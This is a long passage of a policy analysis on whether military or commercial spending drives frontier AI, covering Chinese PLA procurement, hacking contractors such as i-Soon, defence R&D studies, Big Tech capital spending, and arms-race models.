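Nontraditional vendors made up almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations and won the most contracts, 764, but the state firms still got most of the money. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were less than 15 years old. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. Another, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which private firms had almost never done before.

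So fusion has brought in new suppliers without displacing the old ones. McFaul and colleagues say that private firms still face high barriers and that state arms makers remain sheltered from competition, especially for major weapons. They also can't tell whether the policy caused the change, because China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same years and some of these firms would probably have sought military customers anyway.

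The notices are a weaker guide to how much the PLA spends, because about a quarter give no price and classified purchases are missing. The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total is less than the combined ceilings of the Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies in 2025, but it doesn't show that China spends less, since classified spending could be many times larger. The number of notices rose by about a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

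### An army that downloads its models

The PLA gets its language models from commercial companies. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. To their knowledge, commercial companies, not the government, develop China's most capable models. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is the clearest public sign that the PLA wants language models for cyber operations, though it doesn't show that anyone has used DeepSeek against a real target.

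Private firms have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that sells computers with Huawei chips. It appeared to be a model of military-civil fusion until the military barred it from procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents.

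DeepSeek may earn nothing from these deals, because its models are open-weight and a contractor can adapt one without paying. In that case, the army's money doesn't help fund a better model.

PLA specialists also disagree about how good the models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praise DeepSeek for needing little computing power, which would suit drones and ships that lose contact with headquarters. Experts at the army's artillery academy reply that DeepSeek's R1 model is far too big for a small drone, and that the more compact V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

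The PLA's chip requests fit the same pattern. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes an analysis of more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025, in which units asked for specific chip models 540 times. In May 2025, one laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Nvidia responded to such findings by pointing out that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. The comparison is fair, even though Nvidia wants to sell to China and so has good reason to play the findings down. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt someone else's model but far too few to train a frontier one. If the PLA is training its own frontier models, it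 isn't buying the hardware through public tenders.

### i-Soon and the hackers for hire

China's spies and police also buy hacking services from private companies. In February 2024 someone posted more than 570 internal files from one of them, i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by SentinelOne, did not confirm that the files were authentic, but later evidence suggests they are. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connected the company to hacking groups that researchers were already tracking. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers, though no court has tested the charges.

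Of 120 i-Soon agreements in the leak, 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security and only one with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. The buyers were provincial and local offices. For instance, i-Soon offered a police bureau in Xinjiang data on Uyghurs abroad that it had taken from airlines, telecoms companies and foreign ministries. On this evidence, domestic security drives the market more than preparation for war does, though one company's customers can't represent the whole trade and the PLA may prefer its own hackers.

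American prosecutors say i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and often hacked first and looked for a buyer afterwards. It sold or tried to sell data to at least 43 bureaus. This practice gives the state many intrusions it didn't have to plan, but it also produces waste and fraud. i-Soon colluded with a rival, Chengdu 404, to fix bids at the government's expense, and its staff complained in chats about bad pay and police clients they considered stupid.

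Low pay gives i-Soon a weaker reason to automate than an American contractor has, though still a strong one. Most of its technical staff in Chengdu earned between about $1,400 and $2,200 a month, or very roughly $12 an hour. In the earlier cost example, an AI agent was 37 times cheaper per success than a human team at $100 an hour. At $12 an hour, the same formula gives a cost per success of $2,400 with people and $360 with an agent, making the agent about seven times cheaper.

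### The 2021 vulnerability rule

Contractors need vulnerabilities, and since September 2021 a Chinese rule has required companies to report them to the state. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the main study of the rule, attributes it jointly to the police ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that the rule forbids disclosure to foreign entities, though the rule's text makes an exception for the product's own maker. Patching usually takes much longer than two days, and until it is done, anyone who has read the report knows of a flaw that can still be exploited.

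What happens to the reports is less certain. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* summarises Cary and Del Rosso as finding that state-sponsored hackers get them. The USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, also concludes that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, exploits flaws reported to the government. The duty to report is set out in public law, but links between reports and particular intrusions are mostly inferred. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese groups were using more zero-days, but the rise could have other causes, including better detection.

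Hacking contests may be another source of zero-days. In the i-Soon chats, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest. The researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system".

The rule could also work against the state. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) warned that it might discourage Chinese researchers from looking for flaws or reporting them. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose engineer had found the severe Log4j flaw and told the software's maker first. Researchers who saw that might keep quiet or work on something else. Losing even a few people would hurt. War on the Rocks finds that a small group of elite researchers has an outsized influence, and that their firms pass the most vulnerabilities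 to state security.

AI may make the pipeline less dependent on that group. The PLA saw this possibility early. One of its universities won China's first automated flaw-finding contest in 2017, and the military was running its own contests in 2019, according to CSET's *Robot Hacking Games*. General models now find flaws in bulk, and a Chinese software company that pays for one to find flaws in its own code must also send the results to the ministry. The state therefore gets more zero-days without buying a model or paying to develop a better one.

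### What China's AI companies are racing for

If the army mostly takes what the companies make, the companies' motives matter more than the army's. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and aren't trying to reach AGI. In his view, China is running several AI races at once, and they differ from the American one.

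Chinese companies need efficient models because they have far less capital than American companies, and because American export controls and limited domestic production leave them with fewer and weaker chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. So Chinese engineers design models that use only part of their parameters for each word, or that store numbers less precisely to save memory. They also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. American companies accuse several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale without permission. Chan thinks the accusation is serious but that distillation doesn't explain all of China's progress.

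Chinese AI companies also compete for users. Their free, downloadable models attract developers who would not have signed up with an unfamiliar Chinese company, and cloud providers such as Alibaba can then sell those developers computing power. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026).

China is also putting AI into machines. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe a belief in Beijing that the main goal is AI that can act by itself in the physical world. Chinese firms already dominate much of the supply chain for batteries, sensors and motors. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state investment fund.

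The weak point in Chan's argument is that a company short of chips would behave much the same whether or not it wanted AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they want it. Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to shortages and partly to policy, and which matters more will become clear only if China has plenty of chips. He will look right if domestic production grows as planned and the leading companies still focus on cheap models and robots. If they start enormous training runs instead, they were pursuing the other races only until they had enough chips.

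Neither outcome would make the army the main driver. These companies act mostly to sell cloud services, cope with scarce chips and please civilian planners, and very little to win military tenders. Still, the PLA gains from each of these races. An efficient model fits more easily into a vehicle, an open one is free to copy, and PLA units have already asked for Unitree's robot dogs.

The case for a military motive is strongest in chips. Chan compares China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project and says that American controls sped it up. Chinese leaders fear depending on a possible enemy, which is a security motive even when the chips are used in civilian products such as shopping apps. This kind of state support could advance Chinese AI a great deal even if none of it comes through army contracts.

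### Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Russia has large hacking services but no AI company near the frontier, so it uses models built elsewhere. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, a malicious program that used a Qwen model, hosted on an American website, to write its commands. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a group within Russian military intelligence. The program was fairly crude, but Russian spies apparently used a free Chinese model to attack Ukrainians, much as Joshua Saxe predicted states would.

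Israel is the best example of spin-off, mostly through people who leave the military for civilian work. Veterans of its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, founded Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, two of the world's largest cyber security companies. Israel's military also built its own AI targeting aids, Lavender and Gospel. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military disputed that account and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. The military also uses AI from civilian companies, and the Associated Press found that its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose steeply after October 2023. A government that rents AI from abroad risks losing access to it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit over the surveillance of Palestinians' phone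 calls.

Ukraine uses AI mostly to find targets and guide drones. In 2024, a deputy defence minister said that its Avengers system, which scans drone video, was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Much of the demand for autonomy comes from jamming, because a drone that loses its radio link must recognise its target without a pilot. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers to do this in the last moments of flight.

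### Do smaller wars speed up the great powers?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to wars like the one in Ukraine. Its category covers civil wars, proxy wars and any other war in which great powers don't fight each other, so it includes Ukraine even though Russia is a combatant. In such wars, armies develop AI under pressure and in real conditions. Allies and suppliers spread the results, rivals see what works, and the great powers spend more to keep up.

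Part of their concern is that this makes a great-power war more likely. They write the indirect risk as a product:

chance of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars

The instability effect is 1 if smaller wars don't change the chance of a great-power war. A value of 1.1 would make that chance 10% higher, whatever the other two numbers were. Kempkey and colleagues give no figure, but they think the effect is above 1. They call its size uncertain and possibly modest, and are much more confident that smaller wars speed up the technology.

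The war in Ukraine has cut development cycles for drones from years to months, and other states have learned from it. Kempkey and colleagues cite estimates that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iranian designs tested in Ukraine have improved weapons that Iran later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Most of this exchange involves parts, designs and experience, though, and little of it involves AI.

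The link to great-power spending is plausible but weaker. The Pentagon cited recent wars when it asked for $53.6 billion for drones, which fits the argument, but a Senate committee then offered $3 billion. Kempkey and colleagues also concede that much of the investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war, because armies were already modernising.

There is no sign that the war in Ukraine has advanced frontier models. The Lancet's computer is a commercial product that robot makers also buy, and recognising a tank in a video is a narrow task by current standards. Engineers in the war adapted the technology they could get, as the commenter who answered Alex Ray expected. The cyber side of the war fits the larger prediction even less well, because Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's networks for years, but what foreign armies wanted after watching the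 war was drones.

Combat data may be the exception, because no civilian company can film millions of hours of drone warfare. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their AI models on his country's recordings. A model trained on them would have a capability that companies had no commercial reason to develop, although it would be more useful for finding targets such as tanks than for cyberattacks on targets such as a power company's network.

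## Whether military or commercial money moves the AI frontier

Combat footage is a small contribution compared with what armed forces gave computing in its first decades. The American military funded one of the first machines that could learn, paid for the physically largest computers ever built, and bought most of the early microchips. That history makes it plausible that military demand could drive AI again.

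### Four military bets on computing

In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. His perceptron changed the strength of its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. At a press demonstration in July 1958, a computer simulating it learned within about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, and most of the remaining funding went elsewhere. Today's models still learn by adjusting connection strengths to reduce errors, but they have many more layers.

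The Air Force spent far more on SAGE, a system that combined radar reports on Soviet bombers and guided fighters towards them. Its computers grew out of Whirlwind, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy. IBM built the production machines, each with about 50,000 vacuum tubes. By the time the network was finished in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had missiles that SAGE couldn't stop. The system was much more useful to the computer industry than to air defence. It brought reliable magnetic memory, interactive screens and computers linked by telephone line into regular use, and IBM applied what it had learned to an airline reservation system. IBM also earned about $500 million from SAGE in the 1950s, when few civilian customers wanted a computer.

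Integrated circuits are a different case, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented them mostly with their own money. In 1962 circuits cost about $50 each, too much for most civilian products, and military and space programmes bought practically all of them. The largest customers were the Minuteman II missile and the guidance computer for NASA's Apollo spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33 and the defence share of output to 37%. The government paid the high early prices while manufacturers learned to make the circuits cheaply.

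DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative came closest to the programme that Alex Ray fears. It began in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese project, and spent about $1 billion over a decade pursuing machine intelligence. DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run naval battles. The vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows easily confused it, and DARPA dropped the plan to combine the parts into a general machine intelligence. The money did help speech recognition and parallel computing. But nobody knew how to build general machine intelligence in 1983, and a bigger budget would probably not have changed that.

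Later DARPA projects also had civilian results. A project to build an office assistant that could learn led to Siri, and many of the engineers who later worked on robotaxis trained in DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles.

The work behind today's language models owes less to the military. Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked the Pentagon's role in funding AI. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two Nvidia chips made for video games. Five years later, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models have used since. Military money had mattered most when there was hardly any civilian market, but by 2012 the civilian market for both the chips and the software was very large.

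### Defence research and private research

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the projects that succeeded. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked instead for a general effect of public research funding on companies' own research spending. They used data on 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009, and on more than 12,000 French firms between 1980 and 2015. Public money might replace research that companies would have funded anyway (crowding out), or it might lead them to spend more of their own money (crowding in).

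A correlation between government and private research spending can't show how one affects the other, because governments may fund industries that are already booming or rescue ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence budgets that had little to do with any industry's prospects, such as the cuts after the Cold War and the increases after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A military build-up sends more research money to aerospace than to textiles, so they predicted how much of the change in national defence research spending would go to each industry. They then checked whether private research rose more in industries with larger predicted amounts.

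A 10% increase in public research money led to about 5% more privately funded research in the same industry a year later. The preferred estimate is an elasticity of 0.518 with a standard error of 0.204, so the data are consistent with an increase of roughly 1% to 9%. For American aerospace in 2002, the estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence research brought in another $1.9 billion of private research. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

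Moretti and colleagues give several possible reasons. For instance, a laboratory built for a military project can also serve a civilian one, and a public contract helps a firm that can't borrow. They don't claim that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation, because they didn't compare it with other public research. The effect on the wider economy was small. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which they estimate added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

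The Second World War was a far larger shock. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects all 2,254 contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that paid universities and companies for war research. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. At the height of the war, it funded nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the modern share.

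Gross and Sampat compared "clusters", each one field of technology in one county. Before 1940, patenting grew no faster in the clusters that OSRD would later fund heavily than in others. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. MIT's radar laboratory was in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back when it ended, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level. The later growth didn't depend on further government money or on the original contractors. Much of it came from new firms and firms that moved in.

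Some of that gap could be inventors who would otherwise have worked in another county, which would add nothing to the national total. But Gross and Sampat also found that after the war, patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50% more in America than in Britain and France. They compared funded with unfunded fields inside each country, so the general damage to European economies doesn't explain the difference. A sudden, large military research programme can therefore change what a country invents for decades.

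### Why those estimates may not apply to AI

Both studies describe periods in which the government was a major funder of the research in question. The elasticity from Moretti and colleagues shows why this matters. It can be turned into dollars with a simple formula:

extra private dollars per public dollar = 0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

If the government pays for 15% of an industry's research, each extra public dollar brings in about $2.90. The same formula gives $51 if the government pays for 1%, and $517 if it pays for 0.1%. The last figure is not a believable return on Pentagon funding for an AI company. The estimate comes from industries where public money was a substantial part of research funding, so it can't be applied to an industry where the public share is tiny.

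Crowding out is also a greater danger when the things researchers need are scarce. Microsoft told investors that it would be short of computing capacity through at least 2026, and attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher prices for memory chips and other components. If the Pentagon had received its $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure this year, it would have bid for the same chips. Part of that money would have gone to higher prices, and companies would have had to do without some of the computers the Pentagon bought.

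Most of the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies also look more like purchases than research funding. Moretti and colleagues ran placebo tests on defence purchases that involved no research and found no link between those purchases and private research. The history of the integrated circuit suggests that purchases can matter a great deal, but chipmakers in 1962 had almost no customers besides the government, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers.

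In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD's methods remain relevant in a crisis, but they warn against generalising too freely from that war because today's research system is bigger, better developed and global. A wartime government could make radar a national priority when few people were working on it, but it would be hard to do the same for language models, which are already a priority for the richest companies in the world.

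### $46 billion against $725 billion

In the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion that year on data centres, chips and other capital projects, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request for AI infrastructure is about 6% of the $725 billion.

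The companies' October results hardly change the ratio. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their latest spending plans at between $720 billion and $740 billion in total. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they would spend as much as the Pentagon's request in about 20 days, and as much as OSRD's entire research budget for the Second World War, a little over $9 billion in 2022 prices, in four or five days.

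Other military sums are useful for comparison. This table measures them against $730 billion, the middle of Fitzgerald's range.

| Sum | Amount | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ceilings of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Pentagon request for AI infrastructure (not enacted) | $46.0 billion | 6.3% |
| Whole request for next-generation technology and autonomy (not enacted) | $102.5 billion | 14.0% |
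| Entire US intelligence budget, fiscal 2024 | $106.3 billion | 14.6% |

The last line shows a limit to how much secret spending could matter. American intelligence agencies could secretly spend a tenth of their budget on AI, but that would be only about 1.5% of what the four companies spend. Parts of the Pentagon's budget are classified too, but a secret programme as large as the companies' would need most of the defence budget.

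The 6% also compares a government budget year that began in October 2026 with company plans for a year that was nearly over by then. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would make the Pentagon's request less than 5% of their total. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, which would lower the share to 3.5%.

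The comparison exaggerates commercial spending on the frontier, however. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of the computing power these companies buy runs their existing products or is rented to other businesses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If only half of the $730 billion paid for frontier development, the Pentagon's request would equal about 13% of that half. Even this would overstate the Pentagon's contribution, because most of its computers would probably have run models rather than trained them.

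Governments can also help without spending much. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. A loan guarantee might never cost the taxpayer anything, but if it cut the interest rate on $100 billion of loans for data centres from 7% to 5%, it would save their owners $2 billion a year. The government has also taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, partly with money from a programme to make secure chips for the military. None of this support is included in the 6%, and not all of it is military demand, since a government might support chips and electricity for the sake of jobs or cheaper power.

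A large, dependable customer can also persuade a company to build something that would otherwise be too risky, as the Minuteman programme did with chipmakers. AI companies seem to need such a customer much less. According to 王, Microsoft alone had $677 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered at the end of September, mostly from commercial customers. The four Pentagon agreements, at their maximum value, total about 0.1% of that.

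That could change if the companies run short of cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left over in the past year after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive told investors that "We can fund this plan", and he may well be right. But a company that has to borrow cares more about reassuring its lenders, and having a government that considers AI vital to national security as a customer reassures them.

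### Kaplan on algorithms

All these comparisons assume that money for computers moves the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disagrees in part. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the computing needed to train a model to the same level, through better algorithms or data.

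Kaplan has better data than any outsider, and others had reached similar conclusions. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who also considers gains in computing efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration.

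Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during real training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which is 0.3% of the Pentagon's request. The sixteen H100s that a Chinese military laboratory sought in 2025 would take about 500 years to perform that many operations.

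Anthropic's "most" may leave out its strongest models, which are the ones that matter here. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the statement is compatible with those models having used more. The $140 million also covers only the training of the final model. It leaves out the salaries of the people who worked out what to train and the cost of their experiments, many of which failed.

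Those experiments need a lot of computing, so algorithms and money are hard to separate. Some improvements also work only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves almost nothing in a small training run but is four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with few chips might try that design and discard it. This fits the view of Kaplan, who still calls computing perhaps the most important resource.

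The disclosure makes a government training centre look like a weaker way to lead the field, because the Pentagon would be buying the part of the process that has contributed less and would still lack the methods. But it also makes a state programme look more affordable. If a defence ministry could hire or compel the right few hundred people, it could train a model near the present frontier for less than the price of two F-35 fighters a week. The weapons programme Ray fears is therefore limited more by talent than by money, and most people with that talent work for companies.

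### What would be missing without military demand?

One way to test the strong claim that the military is the main driver is to check, for a particular model, whether the company received military money before it decided to train the model, and whether the amount was enough to affect that decision.

GPT-4 is a clear case of commercial money moving the frontier. OpenAI released it in March 2023, when the company's rules banned military use. OpenAI lifted the general ban in January 2024, and it already had a very large civilian business by the time it signed its Pentagon agreement in 2025. Mythos Preview is nearly as clear a case, because its hacking skill was a by-product of training that ordinary businesses pay for.

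Anthropic's falling-out with the Pentagon early in 2026 has since provided something close to an experiment. If military business had been important to the company's progress, losing it should have slowed the company down, but it did no visible harm. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on Kaplan's post, his charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The last is clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. One company's experience can't show what would happen if all military demand disappeared, and Anthropic may hope to win the Pentagon back.

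Without military customers, the missing products would mostly be adaptations. There would be no Maven Smart System, no GenAI.mil and no versions of commercial models for classified networks. Drones would be worse at recognising tanks. Banks would still be building agents to hunt for intruders, but Army Cyber Command would not.

A rough estimate of the delay is possible as well. Suppose military money adds a fraction f to private spending every year, and private spending grows at a rate g. Total spending then reaches any given level earlier than private spending alone would, by

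years gained = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Take the Pentagon's request in full, so that f is 6.3%, and assume generously that it displaces no private spending.

| Yearly growth in private spending | Time gained |
|---|---|
| 77% (as planned for 2026) | 39 days |
| 37% (if spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027) | 71 days |
| 10% | 234 days |

At the current pace of private investment, even money that Congress has refused would have brought the same spending forward by only about six weeks. The Pentagon's $0.8 billion in agreements with the four companies would have brought it forward by less than a day. These results fit the weak claim by a wide margin, but they show only rough size because the formula treats all spending as equally useful and ignores algorithms.

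The last row of the table is the best argument for taking the strong claim seriously in the longer run. When private spending barely grows, the same military budget buys a much longer lead, and if private spending stopped growing, military money could be what kept the frontier moving. The prediction is about decades, and commercial booms seldom last that long. A crash in AI shares, several years of poor returns on data centres, or a sudden shortage of lenders could slow or stop the growth in private spending. Governments don't need a profit, so a ministry that feared a rival's cyber operations might keep paying when investors would not.

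Military funding hasn't always been steady either. DARPA cut its support for AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after earlier projects disappointed, and both cuts deepened the research slumps now called "AI winters". So the military might not become the main driver of AI development even if a slump in commercial funding gave it the chance.

### Is an AI Manhattan Project inevitable?

A government can steer AI development without outspending the companies if it can take control of them. The Defense Production Act already lets an American president order firms to put defence contracts ahead of other work. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would go much further. He thought AI would become decisive for military power, and that by about 2027 or 2028 the leading researchers would be working on a secret government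 project at a secure site. If he is right, comparing budgets is a poor way to predict who will drive AI in the 2030s.

Critics reply that his premises would also have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. No modern army can fight without electricity, steel or computers, and states that had them early gained an enormous advantage. Yet private firms developed and supplied most of them, and governments remained customers, often not the largest ones. A government can leave most of a bomber's supply chain open, including the power grid, and guard only the last few steps, such as the design of the aircraft. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of the process.

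Whether AI resembles the bomb or electricity depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a weapon. If a model needs secret data, special software and knowledge of a particular target before it is useful in war, a state can rent the model and guard the rest. American cyber units mostly seem to work this way now. But models are starting to need less of this extra work. The Astra models, for example, made their own tools to get through Zero Energy. A state has more to gain from controlling the model itself when it has less to add.

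The comparison to bombers has another problem. The last steps are worth guarding only if they are hard to copy, and the software that turns a model into an agent has been fairly cheap to build. The hard parts are the chips and the training methods, which belong to the companies. A government that wanted to keep a rival behind would therefore have reason to protect the laboratories, at least against theft, and could do so through security rules and inspections without owning anything.

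Kaplan's disclosure makes a takeover somewhat more tempting and less likely to work. If methods matter more than computing, what researchers know is more valuable, which strengthens the case for keeping it secret. But many companies and several governments could assemble a cluster large enough to train a model that takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so seizing the largest data centres would not prevent others from catching up. Officials may also be convinced to act only after a dramatic event. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones in cyber tests, so the advantage officials seized might not last long.

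A government takeover of AI laboratories is possible but far from inevitable, and it wouldn't necessarily speed up AI development. When the Manhattan Project hired its scientists, no company was building an atomic bomb. A government AI project would have to take over laboratories that are already working as fast as they can, and many of their researchers are foreign citizens who would have trouble getting a security clearance.

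## How rivalry feeds on itself

A government that considers taking over its AI laboratories usually fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first. The rival can see the takeover, or the speeches and budget requests that precede it, and has to decide how to respond. If each response gives the other side a new reason to spend, the spending can continue after the original dispute has ended.

### The security dilemma

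In what political scientists call a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that its severity depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Coastal forts can't be used to invade, so a country can build them without frightening its neighbours. When attackers have the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, even a peaceful state has to arm as though it planned to attack.

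Cyber tools for spying and for attack look alike because both operations begin with the same steps. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argued that even a purely defensive state has reasons to break into a rival's networks, since that is the best way to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. The rival sees the intrusion but not the defensive motive. Pre-positioning, which means gaining access ahead of a possible attack, also has to happen in peacetime, when it looks unprovoked.

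States can't reassure each other by revealing their cyber capabilities. A state can let foreign inspectors count its missiles, but a zero-day loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of it. AI makes verification even harder because progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND. Commercial companies also lead much of the work, on timetables that may not match their governments' plans. When U.S. Army Cyber Command trains AI agents to hunt intruders, Chinese officers have to consider that similar agents could be used to break into networks.

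Secrecy can also delay the cycle, because a state can't react to something it hasn't noticed. Volt Typhoon was inside American networks for years before Washington described the campaign. States therefore tend to react to cyber operations in bursts, after a discovery, and they base their response on a guess about what they haven't found.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wrote down the best-known mathematical model of an arms race:

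dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The terms k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each state back. The terms g and h are grievances, or reasons to arm that would remain even if the rival had no weapons.

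The arms stop growing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) ÷ (ab − kl)

The two states settle at those levels only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs fear. Suppose that the states are identical, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10 in arbitrary units, and that both start with no arms. Each state's arms then grow at a rate of (k − 1)x + 10.

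| Years | Arms of each state if k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each state if k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,680 |

With the weaker reaction, both states settle at 20, but with the stronger one their levels never stop rising. A stable rivalry can still be very expensive. At k = l = 0.9, each state settles at 100, five times the level at 0.5.

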